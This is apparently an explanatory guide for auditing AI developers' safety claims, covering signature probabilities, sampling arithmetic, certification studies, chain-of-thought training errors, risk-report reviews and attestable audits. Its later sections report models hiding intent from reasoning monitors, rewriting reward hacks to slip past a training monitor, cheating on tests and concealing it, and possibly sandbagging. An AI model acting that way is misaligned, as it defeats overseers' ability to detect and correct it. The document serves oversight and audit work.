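If an outside reviewer signs the claim after the developer's head of safety does, the two signatures are easiest to combine using odds. A belief of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1. One signature should multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 95% divided by 60%, or 1.58. The first signature therefore raises the odds to 6.3 to 1, which is the same 0.86 as before.

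If the reviewer had examined separate evidence and was just as likely to sign a false claim, the auditor could multiply the odds by 1.58 again and get 10 to 1, a probability of 0.91. Ten such signatures would raise the probability above 0.99. But this multiplication is valid only if each signer's mistakes are independent of the others'.

Now suppose the reviewer reads the same test report as the head of safety. In 90% of cases the reviewer signs without checking, and in the other 10% makes a fresh check that is as reliable as the original signature. Once the head of safety has signed, the reviewer signs 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 99.5% of the true claims and 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 96% of the false ones. The likelihood ratio is only 1.04, so belief in the claim rises from 0.864 to 0.868. If the reviewer never makes a fresh check, the second signature doesn't raise belief at all.

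The auditor should therefore ask each additional signer what they looked at that nobody had looked at before.

### How much the auditor may miss

Financial auditors plan their testing with the audit risk formula. Audit risk is the chance that an error big enough to matter, called a material error, gets past everyone:

*audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk*

Inherent risk is the chance that the claim contains a material error before anyone checks it. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss that error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it as well.

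A more ambitious claim is that the filter works in every language the chatbot supports. The auditor thinks this claim is probably wrong as first drafted and therefore sets inherent risk at 0.8. A second team at the developer repeats some of the tests, so the auditor sets control risk at 0.5. The auditor will accept an audit risk of 0.05.

*detection risk = 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.05 ÷ 0.4 = 0.125*

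So the auditor may miss at most 12.5% of the material errors that get past the company. Out of 1,000 claims like this, 800 would start with a material error, and the company would catch 400 of those. The auditor would have to catch 350 of the remaining 400.

A manager's signature lowers control risk only if the manager checked something before signing, and the auditor has to confirm that. If the auditor finds that the second team only reread the first team's report, control risk rises to 1.0. The auditor then has to test more, so as to miss no more than 6.25% of errors.

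The formula treats the chances as independent, although a badly run company probably makes more errors and also catches fewer of them. Its 5% also understates the share of clean opinions that are wrong. In the example, the auditor passes the 600 claims with no remaining error and the 50 whose errors went unnoticed, so 50 ÷ 650, or 7.7%, of the clean opinions are wrong. Even so, writing down 0.8 and 0.5 lets other people dispute them.

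### When every record passes

Suppose the developer says that a safety reviewer approved every change to the filter. The auditor draws change records at random and finds an approval in each one. How many records must the auditor check before relying on the developer's statement?

If 5% of all the records lacked an approval, a single random record would look fine 95% of the time. Two would both look fine 0.95 × 0.95 of the time, and *n* records would all look fine 0.95ⁿ of the time. For 95% confidence, the auditor needs this chance to be no more than 0.05. It is 0.051 for 58 records and 0.049 for 59, so the answer is 59. For any other failure rate *p*, the formula is:

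*n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up*

| Failure rate to rule out | Records needed, with no failures |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

As a shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of clean records gives roughly the highest failure rate that is still plausible. An auditor might sample 25 cases for a routine security control, and even if all 25 are clean, the failure rate could be as high as about 11%.

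The same arithmetic gives the number of records an auditor must check to meet the audit risk formula. To have no more than a 12.5% chance of missing a 5% failure rate, the auditor needs 41 clean records. If control risk rises to 1.0, the auditor needs 55. The figures in the Bayes example could have come from a check of 45 records. A developer that skips approval once in 1,000 changes has about a 96% chance of passing that check, and one that skips it once in 20 has about a 10% chance.

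These numbers hold only under certain conditions:

- The auditor draws at random from a complete list. If the developer picks the 59 records, or has left some off the list, a clean result can't support the 5% limit.
- The auditor recognises every failure. An auditor who notices only four out of five needs 74 records instead of 59.
- Failures don't come in clumps. If one engineer skipped every approval for a week, a sample that happened to miss that week would look perfect.
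- The auditor sees the first sample, not the best one. If 5% of records fail and the developer draws 14 samples of 59, it has an even chance of getting at least one clean sample to show.
- The process hasn't changed since the developer made the records.

If one of the 59 records fails, the auditor can no longer rule out a rate of 5%, and the limit rises to about 8%. An auditor who wants to allow for one failure and still rule out 5% has to plan for 93 records from the start.

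### Seals and certificates compared with outcomes

To replace the illustrative inputs with real ones, someone has to check which claims were true without using the signature as evidence. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, did this for privacy seals, the badges websites displayed to reassure visitors. He used data on about half a million popular sites from SiteAdvisor, where he was on the advisory board. The company's software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

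| Seal | Popular sites with the seal | Untrustworthy among them | Untrustworthy among sites without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

Edelman uses Bayes' rule to show that a seal should raise trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. His counts imply that TRUSTe had certified 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.45, so a visitor who saw its seal should have trusted the site slightly less.

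BBBOnLine did better, probably because it checked more. It required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, whereas TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. But BBBOnLine's result depends on only three bad sites, and its advantage wasn't statistically significant. Careful checking was also slow, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates. It later closed the programme to new applicants.

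In a reply to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants didn't earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's numbers, since a certifier can reject some applicants and still attract a worse group than average. A better objection is that TRUSTe's rules didn't limit how much email a site could send, so a site could follow every rule and still count as untrustworthy in the study. Visitors probably didn't know that, and many would have taken the seal as a sign of general good conduct, as customers may do with an AI developer's ISO certificate.

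The seal's record also got worse. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe certified as of January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 it certified as of January 2006. Edelman had to assume that sites hadn't changed their behaviour in between. An auditor shouldn't rely on a certifier's early reputation for long.

The evidence on workplace safety is more favourable to certificates. OHSAS 18001 was a management-system standard for workplace safety, as ISO/IEC 42001 is for AI. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certifiers' records with US government injury data from 1995 to 2016. They matched workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001 with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed over time. They estimate that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%.

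Safer workplaces were also more likely to seek the certificate. According to LRQA's *ISO 45001* (2022), a podcast about an earlier draft of the study, each additional injury or illness case was associated with 21% lower odds of adopting the standard within two years. Ten certifiers had supplied details of about 1,300 certifications, but BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* puts the number of certified workplaces in the analysis at roughly 300, perhaps because the government surveys only a sample of workplaces each year. LRQA and BSI both sell certification. BSI's "proven" is too strong, because managers who pursued a certificate may have decided at the same time to spend more on safety, and matching on past injuries can't fully rule that out.

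A customer choosing between two suppliers has reason to prefer the certified one, whether the certificate made its workplace safer or companies that were already safe sought the certificate. But a regulator considering compulsory certification needs to know how much certification itself improves safety, because only that effect, the 20% reduction, would carry over to companies that never wanted the certificate.

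*OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) found a much looser link in a survey of 5,147 Spanish firms. Certified firms had 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and uncertified firms had 62, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Certified firms had significantly more fatal accidents, at 0.59 per 1,000 employees against 0.05. The certificates are unlikely to have caused the deaths, because certification was more common in dangerous industries and these averages combine firms from different industries. Both studies could be right if firms in dangerous industries seek certificates most and the safer workplaces within each industry seek them first. The American study's design is better for judging what a certificate adds, but a reader who doesn't know what industry a firm is in could still draw the wrong conclusion from its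 certificate.

### Self-scores and missing notices

The US Department of Defense has a system that could measure how far companies overstate their own security. Contractors must post a self-assessed score in a government database, as Aerospace Corporation's *Supplier Performance Risk System* (2021) explains. The score covers 110 security controls, and Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* puts the maximum at 110. Missing controls can push the score well below zero.

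MeriTalk (2026) reports that in a survey of 302 contractors, the average self-score rose from 33 in 2025 to 51 in 2026. Over the same year, the share who were extremely or very confident in their score's accuracy fell from 89% to 65%. Contractors may have become more realistic as independent assessments approached, or they may have raised their scores faster than they improved their security. The survey doesn't include assessors' scores, so it can't show which.

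According to DCMA's *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)*, the centre's government assessors check contractors against the same standard. A useful study would compare contractors' own scores with the centre's for a random sample of companies and report the average gap. *Federal Contract Eligibility Granted on a Security Score*, published on the anonymous website Forensic Legibility, describes a contractor that had a positive score on file with the government while an assessment in its own records put it at −142. The contractor corrected the score three months after receiving a subpoena and settled for $4.6 million. An auditor should check those details against the Justice Department's papers before using them. Even if they are correct, a single case can only show that the gap can be enormous. This one became known because prosecutors pursued it, so it doesn't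 show how common such gaps are.

New York City's Local Law 144 raises the different problem of how to interpret a missing document. Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent audit for race and gender bias every year and to publish the results. They must also notify applicants. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes how 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

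About 95% of employers published no audit report, but they weren't necessarily breaking the law. It covers a tool only if the tool carries enough weight in the decision, and employers judge that for themselves. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. An employer with no covered tool publishes nothing, and so does one hiding a bad audit, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". A missing report is equally likely in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it can't be used to tell them apart.

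The reports that employers did publish were suspiciously good. Each one gives impact ratios, which are the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the most-selected group. US employers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and only nine of the 386 published ratios were that low. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools do fall below 0.8, and several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios under 0.8 for two groups. The 18 reports contained only 13 different audits, because some employers had posted the same report as their software vendor.

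A regulator's clean review can also be wrong, so an auditor should ask how the regulator carried it out. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that state auditors found 17 potential violations among 32 companies where New York City's own review had found almost none. The state auditors called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

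### Why these rates don't carry over to frontier AI

Neither Edelman's 0.45 nor the 20% fall in injuries belongs in a calculation about a frontier developer. Edelman could count junk mail, and American employers have to report injuries when the government surveys them. Nobody keeps a comparable record of which AI safety claims turned out to be false, so nobody can calculate how often developers sign false ones.

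There are also too few developers to estimate precisely how often such statements are false. Suppose all six companies in the White House accord signed a similar statement and all six statements proved true. If we treat the companies as a random sample and use the same arithmetic as for the records, a false-statement rate of up to 39% would still be plausible. The companies aren't a random sample, and they hire from each other and copy each other's methods, so the plausible upper limit should be even higher.

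The harms also differ. Most workplace injuries are frequent and fairly ordinary, so researchers could detect a 20% change. A management system that reduces routine mistakes at an AI developer might do little to prevent a rare, deliberate attack on its filter.

Finally, the rate depends on the rules the signer works under, as the Gujarat experiment showed. A rate measured under one set of rules may not hold under another, and most of the rules for AI audits are new or not yet in force.

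An auditor can try a range of inputs. If the auditor's initial belief in the claim is 0.80, a signature raises it to 0.93 if developers sign only 30% of their false claims, and leaves it at 0.80 if they sign 95% of them. If the hospital would buy the chatbot at both levels of belief, the auditor doesn't need to narrow the range. If it would buy at 0.93 but not at 0.80, the signature isn't enough to decide, and the auditor has to ask for the records.

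## Testing a developer's statements against its records

An auditor can use records to show that a claim is false, but can't check a broad claim such as "our filter works" directly against a log. The auditor first has to break the claim into smaller statements, each of which a particular record could contradict.

### From a claim to a record

Take the invented developer's claim that its filter blocked 99% of test requests for help in making biological weapons. An auditor could check it like this:

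1. Split the claim. It contains at least four statements: staff sent a certain number of requests, all of them asked for help with biological weapons, the filter blocked 99%, and customers now have the same filter that staff tested. Any one of these could be false while the others are true.
2. Before asking for anything, name the record that would show each statement to be false. To check that customers have the tested filter, the auditor needs the version number in the test log and the one on the live servers. If no imaginable record could contradict a statement, it is too vague, and the developer should rewrite it.
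3. Get the record from the system that produced it. A spreadsheet that someone prepared for the audit may lack some rows. The auditor can watch an engineer query the log instead, keep the text of the query, and compare the number of rows with the system's own total.
4. Re-perform a sample. The auditor draws requests at random from the log, sends them to the filter again, and checks whether the results match.
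5. Look for what is missing. Suppose the system numbered its requests from 1 to 5,000, but the log holds only 4,900, of which the filter blocked 4,851. That is 99%. If the filter let all of the missing 100 through, the true figure is 97%.

An auditor who reruns tests from the developer's list can detect invented results, but not results the developer left out. To find omissions, the auditor has to start from a record kept for another purpose, such as the developer's computing bill. If the bill shows 1,000 hours of testing and the listed tests account for only 900, the developer should explain the other 100.

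### A claim about the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use software to scan this text for signs that a model intends to cheat or deceive. Several safety arguments depend on the developer's claim that it does not train the model against its chain of thought.

The claim matters because reinforcement learning can teach a model to hide misbehaviour from a monitor that reads its reasoning. The model attempts a task, a program called the reward code scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt is called an episode. The reward code sometimes passes the attempt to a grader, another AI model that reads and scores it. If the score depends on the reasoning, the model can learn to write reasoning that looks good. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*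 reports that penalising models' "bad thoughts" didn't stop most of their misbehaviour and made them hide their intent.

The claim splits into at least six statements:

| Statement | Record that could show it to be false |
| --- | --- |
| No reward code received the reasoning | The exact text that the training system sent to the reward code in each episode |
| No score changed because of the reasoning | Scores from the same reward code after the auditor alters the reasoning |
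| Nobody used the reasoning to choose examples for the model to imitate | The settings and code of the filters that selected the examples |
| Nobody kept adjusting the training until a monitor of the reasoning stopped raising alarms | Change requests, and engineers' accounts of why they made each change |
| The same is true of earlier models whose outputs went into the training data | A list of which model produced which data |
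| The same is true of every training run for this model | The list of runs, compared with records of computing time |

Reasonable people can disagree about what counts as training against a model's chain of thought. In an April 2026 risk update on its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic wrote that it hadn't done so, with two exceptions. In one, filters with access to the reasoning had screened some of the training examples taken from earlier models' transcripts. A developer that takes "training" to mean only reinforcement learning might honestly leave this out. The auditor and the developer should therefore agree on a written definition before the auditor sees any records.

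An auditor can start with the training configuration, the file of settings for a run. A line such as "send reasoning to grader: no" is good evidence of what the team intended, but the code for a particular task can ignore the setting. The auditor therefore checks next what data the reward code fetches. If it fetches the whole transcript of an attempt, the reasoning may be included.

Reading all the code may take too long, because a developer trains a model on many tasks, each with its own environment (the task's software, including the reward code). The run logs are more direct evidence because, if the developer kept them in enough detail, they contain the text that the reward code received. An auditor can open random episodes and look for reasoning in that text.

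Opening a few episodes from every environment is better than drawing episodes at random from the whole run, which could easily miss an environment that the developer seldom used. This kind of fault usually comes from an environment's code, so it will probably appear in most of that environment's episodes.

The auditor can then test whether the reasoning affects the score. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests changing only the reasoning in random episodes and running the reward code again. If the score changes, the reward code has probably read the reasoning. Graders can give the same text different scores, so the auditor should also rescore some unaltered episodes. If 3% of unaltered episodes and 20% of altered ones change score, the grader is clearly using the reasoning. If the figures are 3% and 4%, a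 test of 200 episodes is too small to tell.

Interviews with engineers come last because the auditor can ask specific questions by then. An engineer may answer "no" to "Did you train against the chain of thought?" from general belief, but would find it harder to answer "What did the grader for spreadsheet tasks receive in March, and who checked?" that way. It helps to interview engineers separately and ask each one which environments they would worry about, since their answers may point to records that nobody put on the list.

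An auditor can also plant a known fault and see whether the developer's checks catch it. Anthropic did something similar to its training monitor, which looks for reward hacks, or tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly. The monitor reliably flagged about 90% of the realistic hacks that staff gave it. Staff then let Mythos Preview, which could see the monitor's reasoning, rewrite the detectable hacks for up to ten rounds, and about 40% fell below the threshold for a severe issue. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against the monitor. Still, these figures are more useful to an auditor than a statement that "we monitor training", because another team could repeat the test and get a different result.

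### Sincere statements that turned out to be false

The other exception in Anthropic's update was a technical error that let reward code see the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. The error affected three kinds of task: using a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic said it was uncertain how much the error had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

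It wasn't the first such error. According to Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, Anthropic had already disclosed a separate fault in Opus 4.6 that exposed less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood also lists Claude Opus 4, whose reasoning Anthropic exposed, apparently because its staff hadn't decided whether to avoid doing so.

A Redwood Research post praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" where Anthropic had failed, in keeping models' reasoning hidden from the graders used in training. OpenAI then built a system to detect such exposure, scanned its past training runs, and found that some of its own graders had also seen models' reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that this affected 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Before the scan, an OpenAI manager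 could have signed a statement in good faith that graders had not seen models' reasoning, and well-informed outsiders would have believed it.

| Model | Share of reinforcement-learning episodes in which reward code or graders saw the reasoning |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, earlier error | Less than 0.01%, according to Redwood |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, later error | Not given in Anthropic's April update |
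| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8%, according to Anthropic |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5%, according to Redwood's account of OpenAI's disclosure |

Redwood's review of the OpenAI disclosure applies the 8% figure to all three Anthropic models, but Anthropic gave it only for Mythos Preview. An auditor who copied the review's claim would have put an unsupported figure in the audit file.

Redwood estimates that someone could have noticed the 8% error in a few hours when it affected the 4.6 models, and that a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. It suggests inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward code received. A random sample of 100 episodes would have only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of missing an 8% error, but it would miss OpenAI's 1.5% error more than a fifth of the time. Redwood admits that it is guessing about what happened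 inside Anthropic. If its estimate is roughly right, though, it bears on whether a mistaken statement qualifies for California's exception for honest mistakes, which requires the statement to have been reasonable as well as sincere.

These errors show that a statement about training can be false even if nobody lied. The people who sign such a statement usually haven't checked what data the reward code received across millions of episodes. The errors don't show that Anthropic's safety work is careless in general. Redwood points out that Anthropic's risk report made little use of the chain of thought, so protecting it wasn't a top priority, and Anthropic itself disclosed the error.

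### Did the error matter?

When an auditor finds a false statement, the developer will often reply that the error made no difference. OpenAI's main evidence for this, as Redwood describes it, was that scores were much the same whether or not the graders could see the reasoning, and that OpenAI's measure of how well a monitor can read a model's intentions stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.4 Instant again and found that this measure hadn't worsened, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

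This is decent evidence against a large effect, but Redwood's reviewer describes a small one that OpenAI's two measures could have missed. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, which were 1.5% of the total, and the grader marked down only those. That would be 15 in every million episodes. (The review says 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high.) Neither measure would change much, but over a long training run the model might learn to stop mentioning the wish. The reviewer thinks there is about a 3% chance that training suppressed something of this kind. OpenAI staff told him that they considered his example unlikely but couldn't share the reason. He also couldn't publish how much training the model had received, because it is commercially sensitive.

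The reviewer then considers how to treat what OpenAI left out. He finds OpenAI's case very reasonable if the missing facts all favour the company, but "absolutely not convincing" if it chose its evidence to persuade. He comes closest to a middle course, drawing conclusions only from the information he has, and decides that the evidence removes about 80% of the concern the error raised. An auditor would normally take the same course and say so, because a reader who trusts the company less will reach a different answer from the same facts.

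OpenAI showed Redwood a draft, Redwood listed what was missing, and OpenAI answered the most important questions in the published version. This improved the evidence even though Redwood had none of OpenAI's records.

### Written answers to an outsider's questions

Outsiders usually have much less to work with than run logs. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025. According to the copy of METR's report in Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before the release and could read the model's full reasoning.

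METR used software to search GPT-5's reasoning for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose, and concluded that this was unlikely. But if training had taught the model to hide such thoughts, finding no signs of them would be very weak evidence, and the model's answers alone can't reveal how OpenAI trained it. METR therefore also relied on an "assurance checklist", a set of written questions about things it couldn't observe. METR reports in its *Progress Report* (2025) that OpenAI's answers increased its confidence that the test and monitoring results weren't misleading.

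The checklist answers had to be true to support METR's assumptions. Readers also can't judge how demanding the questions were because, as METR researcher Lucas Sato wrote on the forum LessWrong, METR redacted the checklist's specific language. Sato said that none of the redactions affected its conclusions. The wording matters because a developer could answer yes in good faith to "Is the model's reasoning reliable?" for many reasons, while "Did any grader receive the reasoning in any run?" has a definite answer.

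METR used written answers again in June 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model for which it couldn't get a stable capability score. OpenAI updated its answers to the key claims in an earlier risk questionnaire, and METR also had access to the model's raw reasoning. The model cheated in tests, and OpenAI's own incident reports showed it concealing misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model did so. METR argued that if OpenAI could catch these faults, it would probably catch worse ones too, partly because OpenAI doesn't train against the chain of thought.

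That reason is only as reliable as OpenAI's checks, and the company had been wrong about some of its GPT-5.4 training. OpenAI's detection system should help, since an auditor could ask which of GPT-5.6 Sol's training runs it had scanned, when, and with what result. METR noted that if a future model misbehaves less, it may have improved or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that auditors can't determine which from a traditional evaluation before release, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

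An auditor who can get only written answers can still make them easier to check by asking for details that the developer's records could confirm or contradict. The statement "We do not train on the chain of thought" contains no such details. A more checkable answer, invented here as an example, would be "Our scan of 3 June covered all 212 training runs for this model and found reasoning in the input to one grader, which we removed." An auditor who later gets access to the records could check the date, the number of runs and the single exception, perhaps in a day.

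### Sixteen survey answers

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic reasoned that the model couldn't replace the company's entry-level researchers, so it was far from being able to do research on its own. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because the model already had top scores on most of its relevant tests.

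METR obtained the survey questions and other material that Anthropic hadn't published. Its summary of the original review says that METR agreed the risk was very low but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. With that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Readers who saw only that METR agreed wouldn't know that Anthropic's argument had contributed rather little to that judgment.

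The updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines the employee survey in detail. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as those who thought it was 45%, so even a unanimous result couldn't show that the chance was very low.

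Eleven of the 16 participants at first answered that the model did not meet the threshold. Anthropic contacted the other five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Its report then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

METR found that one of the five hadn't directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but Anthropic had reported a missing answer as a "no". METR suggested it would be more accurate to say that one participant didn't directly answer and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after follow-up. The correction changes only one answer in 16, and METR didn't think it overturned the conclusion. But by reporting "none", Anthropic had left out the only sign of uncertainty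 in the result.

The follow-up could bias the survey because Anthropic questioned only employees whose answers implied more risk. Nobody checked whether any of the other 11 had also misread the question, so corrections could move the result in only one direction. METR received only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. It also noticed that employees could see from the survey's title and opening lines that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether to rule out a higher risk level. METR recommended neutral wording, more participants and an option such as "<1% chance".

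METR also objected to Anthropic's inference that a model was low risk if it couldn't fully automate research. A model that ran every experiment while people only set the direction could still speed up AI development enormously, and no survey could resolve that objection. An auditor can confirm every number in a report and still miss such a gap, so it is worth writing out the steps from the evidence to the conclusion as well as checking the evidence.

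Anthropic received METR's list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. On 27 April, METR sent two final versions, one about the report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would make the missing answer clear and so dropped the complaint about it. METR recommended that readers use the original version, which is sensible because an expected correction is only a promise. An auditor should check that the new wording has appeared before treating the matter as closed. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it allowed METR to publish without redactions.

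### The August report and the factor of two

Anthropic's next risk report appeared in August 2026 and covered events up to 15 July, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. By then the disagreement was about a number. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the early-warning threshold Anthropic had set as the point where its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic planned to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development more closely before reaching that threshold.

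Anthropic's public report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low, but still considered it "plausible" that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

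The public sentence could be literally true if the figure were 1.97, but it would also be true at 1.2, and a reader would probably picture a figure lower than Anthropic's own estimate. The auditor can split the claim into "our best estimate is below two", which the private report supports, and "we are confident that the true figure is below two", which it contradicts.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Both conclusions can be right, because an early-warning threshold should be reached before the danger is. Crossing it matters mainly because Anthropic had tied precautions to it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls,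 research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

METR published a separate assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing in October. It worked with internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. According to 80,000 Hours, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on tasks that are easy to measure, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

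On those figures, whether the threshold has been crossed depends on how it is defined. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the speed by a factor of about 1.8. That would meet a threshold based on the overall pace but fall just short of one that counts only AI's contribution. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the documents differently. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her as saying that the threshold appears to have been crossed. The measurements range from 1.3 to 3, which is too wide to settle which view is right. Anthropic and an auditor would have to agree beforehand on what to measure and how sure they need to be.

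METR needed internal records to reach this finding, because they included scores for three models better than any Anthropic had released. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. That argument is very hard to sustain once the internal models are included. The public scores could therefore all have been accurate and still have given a wrong picture of the pace.

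METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied on the day it was published, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood against its safety policy. He also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Outsiders can't redo METR's calculation, but they have a conclusion from someone who saw the records, which is much better than the developer's word.

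### Signed logs and fixed hashes

Cryptography can reduce how much outsiders have to trust whoever holds the records. The basic tool is a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. A common method, SHA-256, produces 64 characters whatever the file's length. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

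A developer can use a hash to commit to a document's contents without revealing them. Before testing its filter, it could publish the hash of a document that contains the test requests and the pass mark. When it releases the document later, anybody can recalculate the hash and confirm that the developer hasn't lowered the pass mark since. The document needs some random text, because if it contained only "95%", an outsider could identify it by hashing every whole percentage from 0 to 100.

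Hashes can protect a log in the same way. Each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it, and every day the developer signs the latest hash with a private key and sends it to the auditor. If somebody changes entry 500 a month later, every later hash changes too, and the log no longer matches what the auditor received. The signature stops the developer from denying that it sent the hash. With a related structure called a Merkle tree, the developer can prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million by revealing only about 20 hashes, without showing the auditor the other entries.

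The developer should send the hash before the auditor chooses the sample. Otherwise the developer could repair the chosen records before handing them over.

Preserving a log's entries doesn't make them true. A developer might have written "no reasoning sent to grader" without checking, and been wrong. It could also have left a whole run out of the log, so the auditor still has to compare the log with the computing bill.

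### Attestable audits

Secure hardware can provide evidence of which program ran on which model. In 2025, researchers at the University of Cambridge led by Christoph Schnabl proposed using it for safety tests, an approach they called attestable audits, and built a prototype with Meta's Llama 3.1 model. The design addresses a common problem, where the developer won't hand over its model's weights and the auditor won't reveal the test questions.

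It depends on a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer that the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip can sign a report of which program is running inside. Engineers call this report an attestation as well, but it is a statement by a machine about code, and no person vouches for anything. In simplified form, an audit would go like this:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on a test program. The developer reads its code to make sure that it can't leak the weights, and both sides record its hash.
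2. The developer encrypts the weights and the auditor encrypts the questions. Each publishes a hash of its own material.
3. A server loads the test program into the enclave. The chip calculates the program's hash and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. Both sides check the signature and confirm that the hash is the one they agreed on. Only then do they send the enclave the keys to decrypt the weights and questions.
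5. The program confirms that the weights and questions match the published hashes, runs the test and calculates the score.
6. The enclave releases the score together with the hashes of the program, weights and questions, all under the chip's signature. It doesn't release the weights or the questions.

Anyone can then verify that this program gave these questions to this model and got this score. If the developer later serves customers from an enclave as well, those customers can check that the model answering them has the same hash as the one tested. Without that check, the developer could pass the test with a cautious model and sell a different one.

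Using enclaves seems to slow recent chips only modestly. Phala Network, which sells this kind of secure computing, reported in 2024 that turning on the protection slowed Nvidia's H100 chips by less than 7% for most typical requests to a language model. That figure doesn't include the work of reviewing the test program or moving a developer's systems into enclaves, which could easily cost more than the extra chip time.

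The method is weaker when the developer owns the computers, because the developer then has physical access to them. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack in which someone with physical access to a server and equipment costing less than $1,000 could extract secret keys and forge the chip's reports. An auditor should prefer a machine that a third party controls, and should ask who could have opened it.

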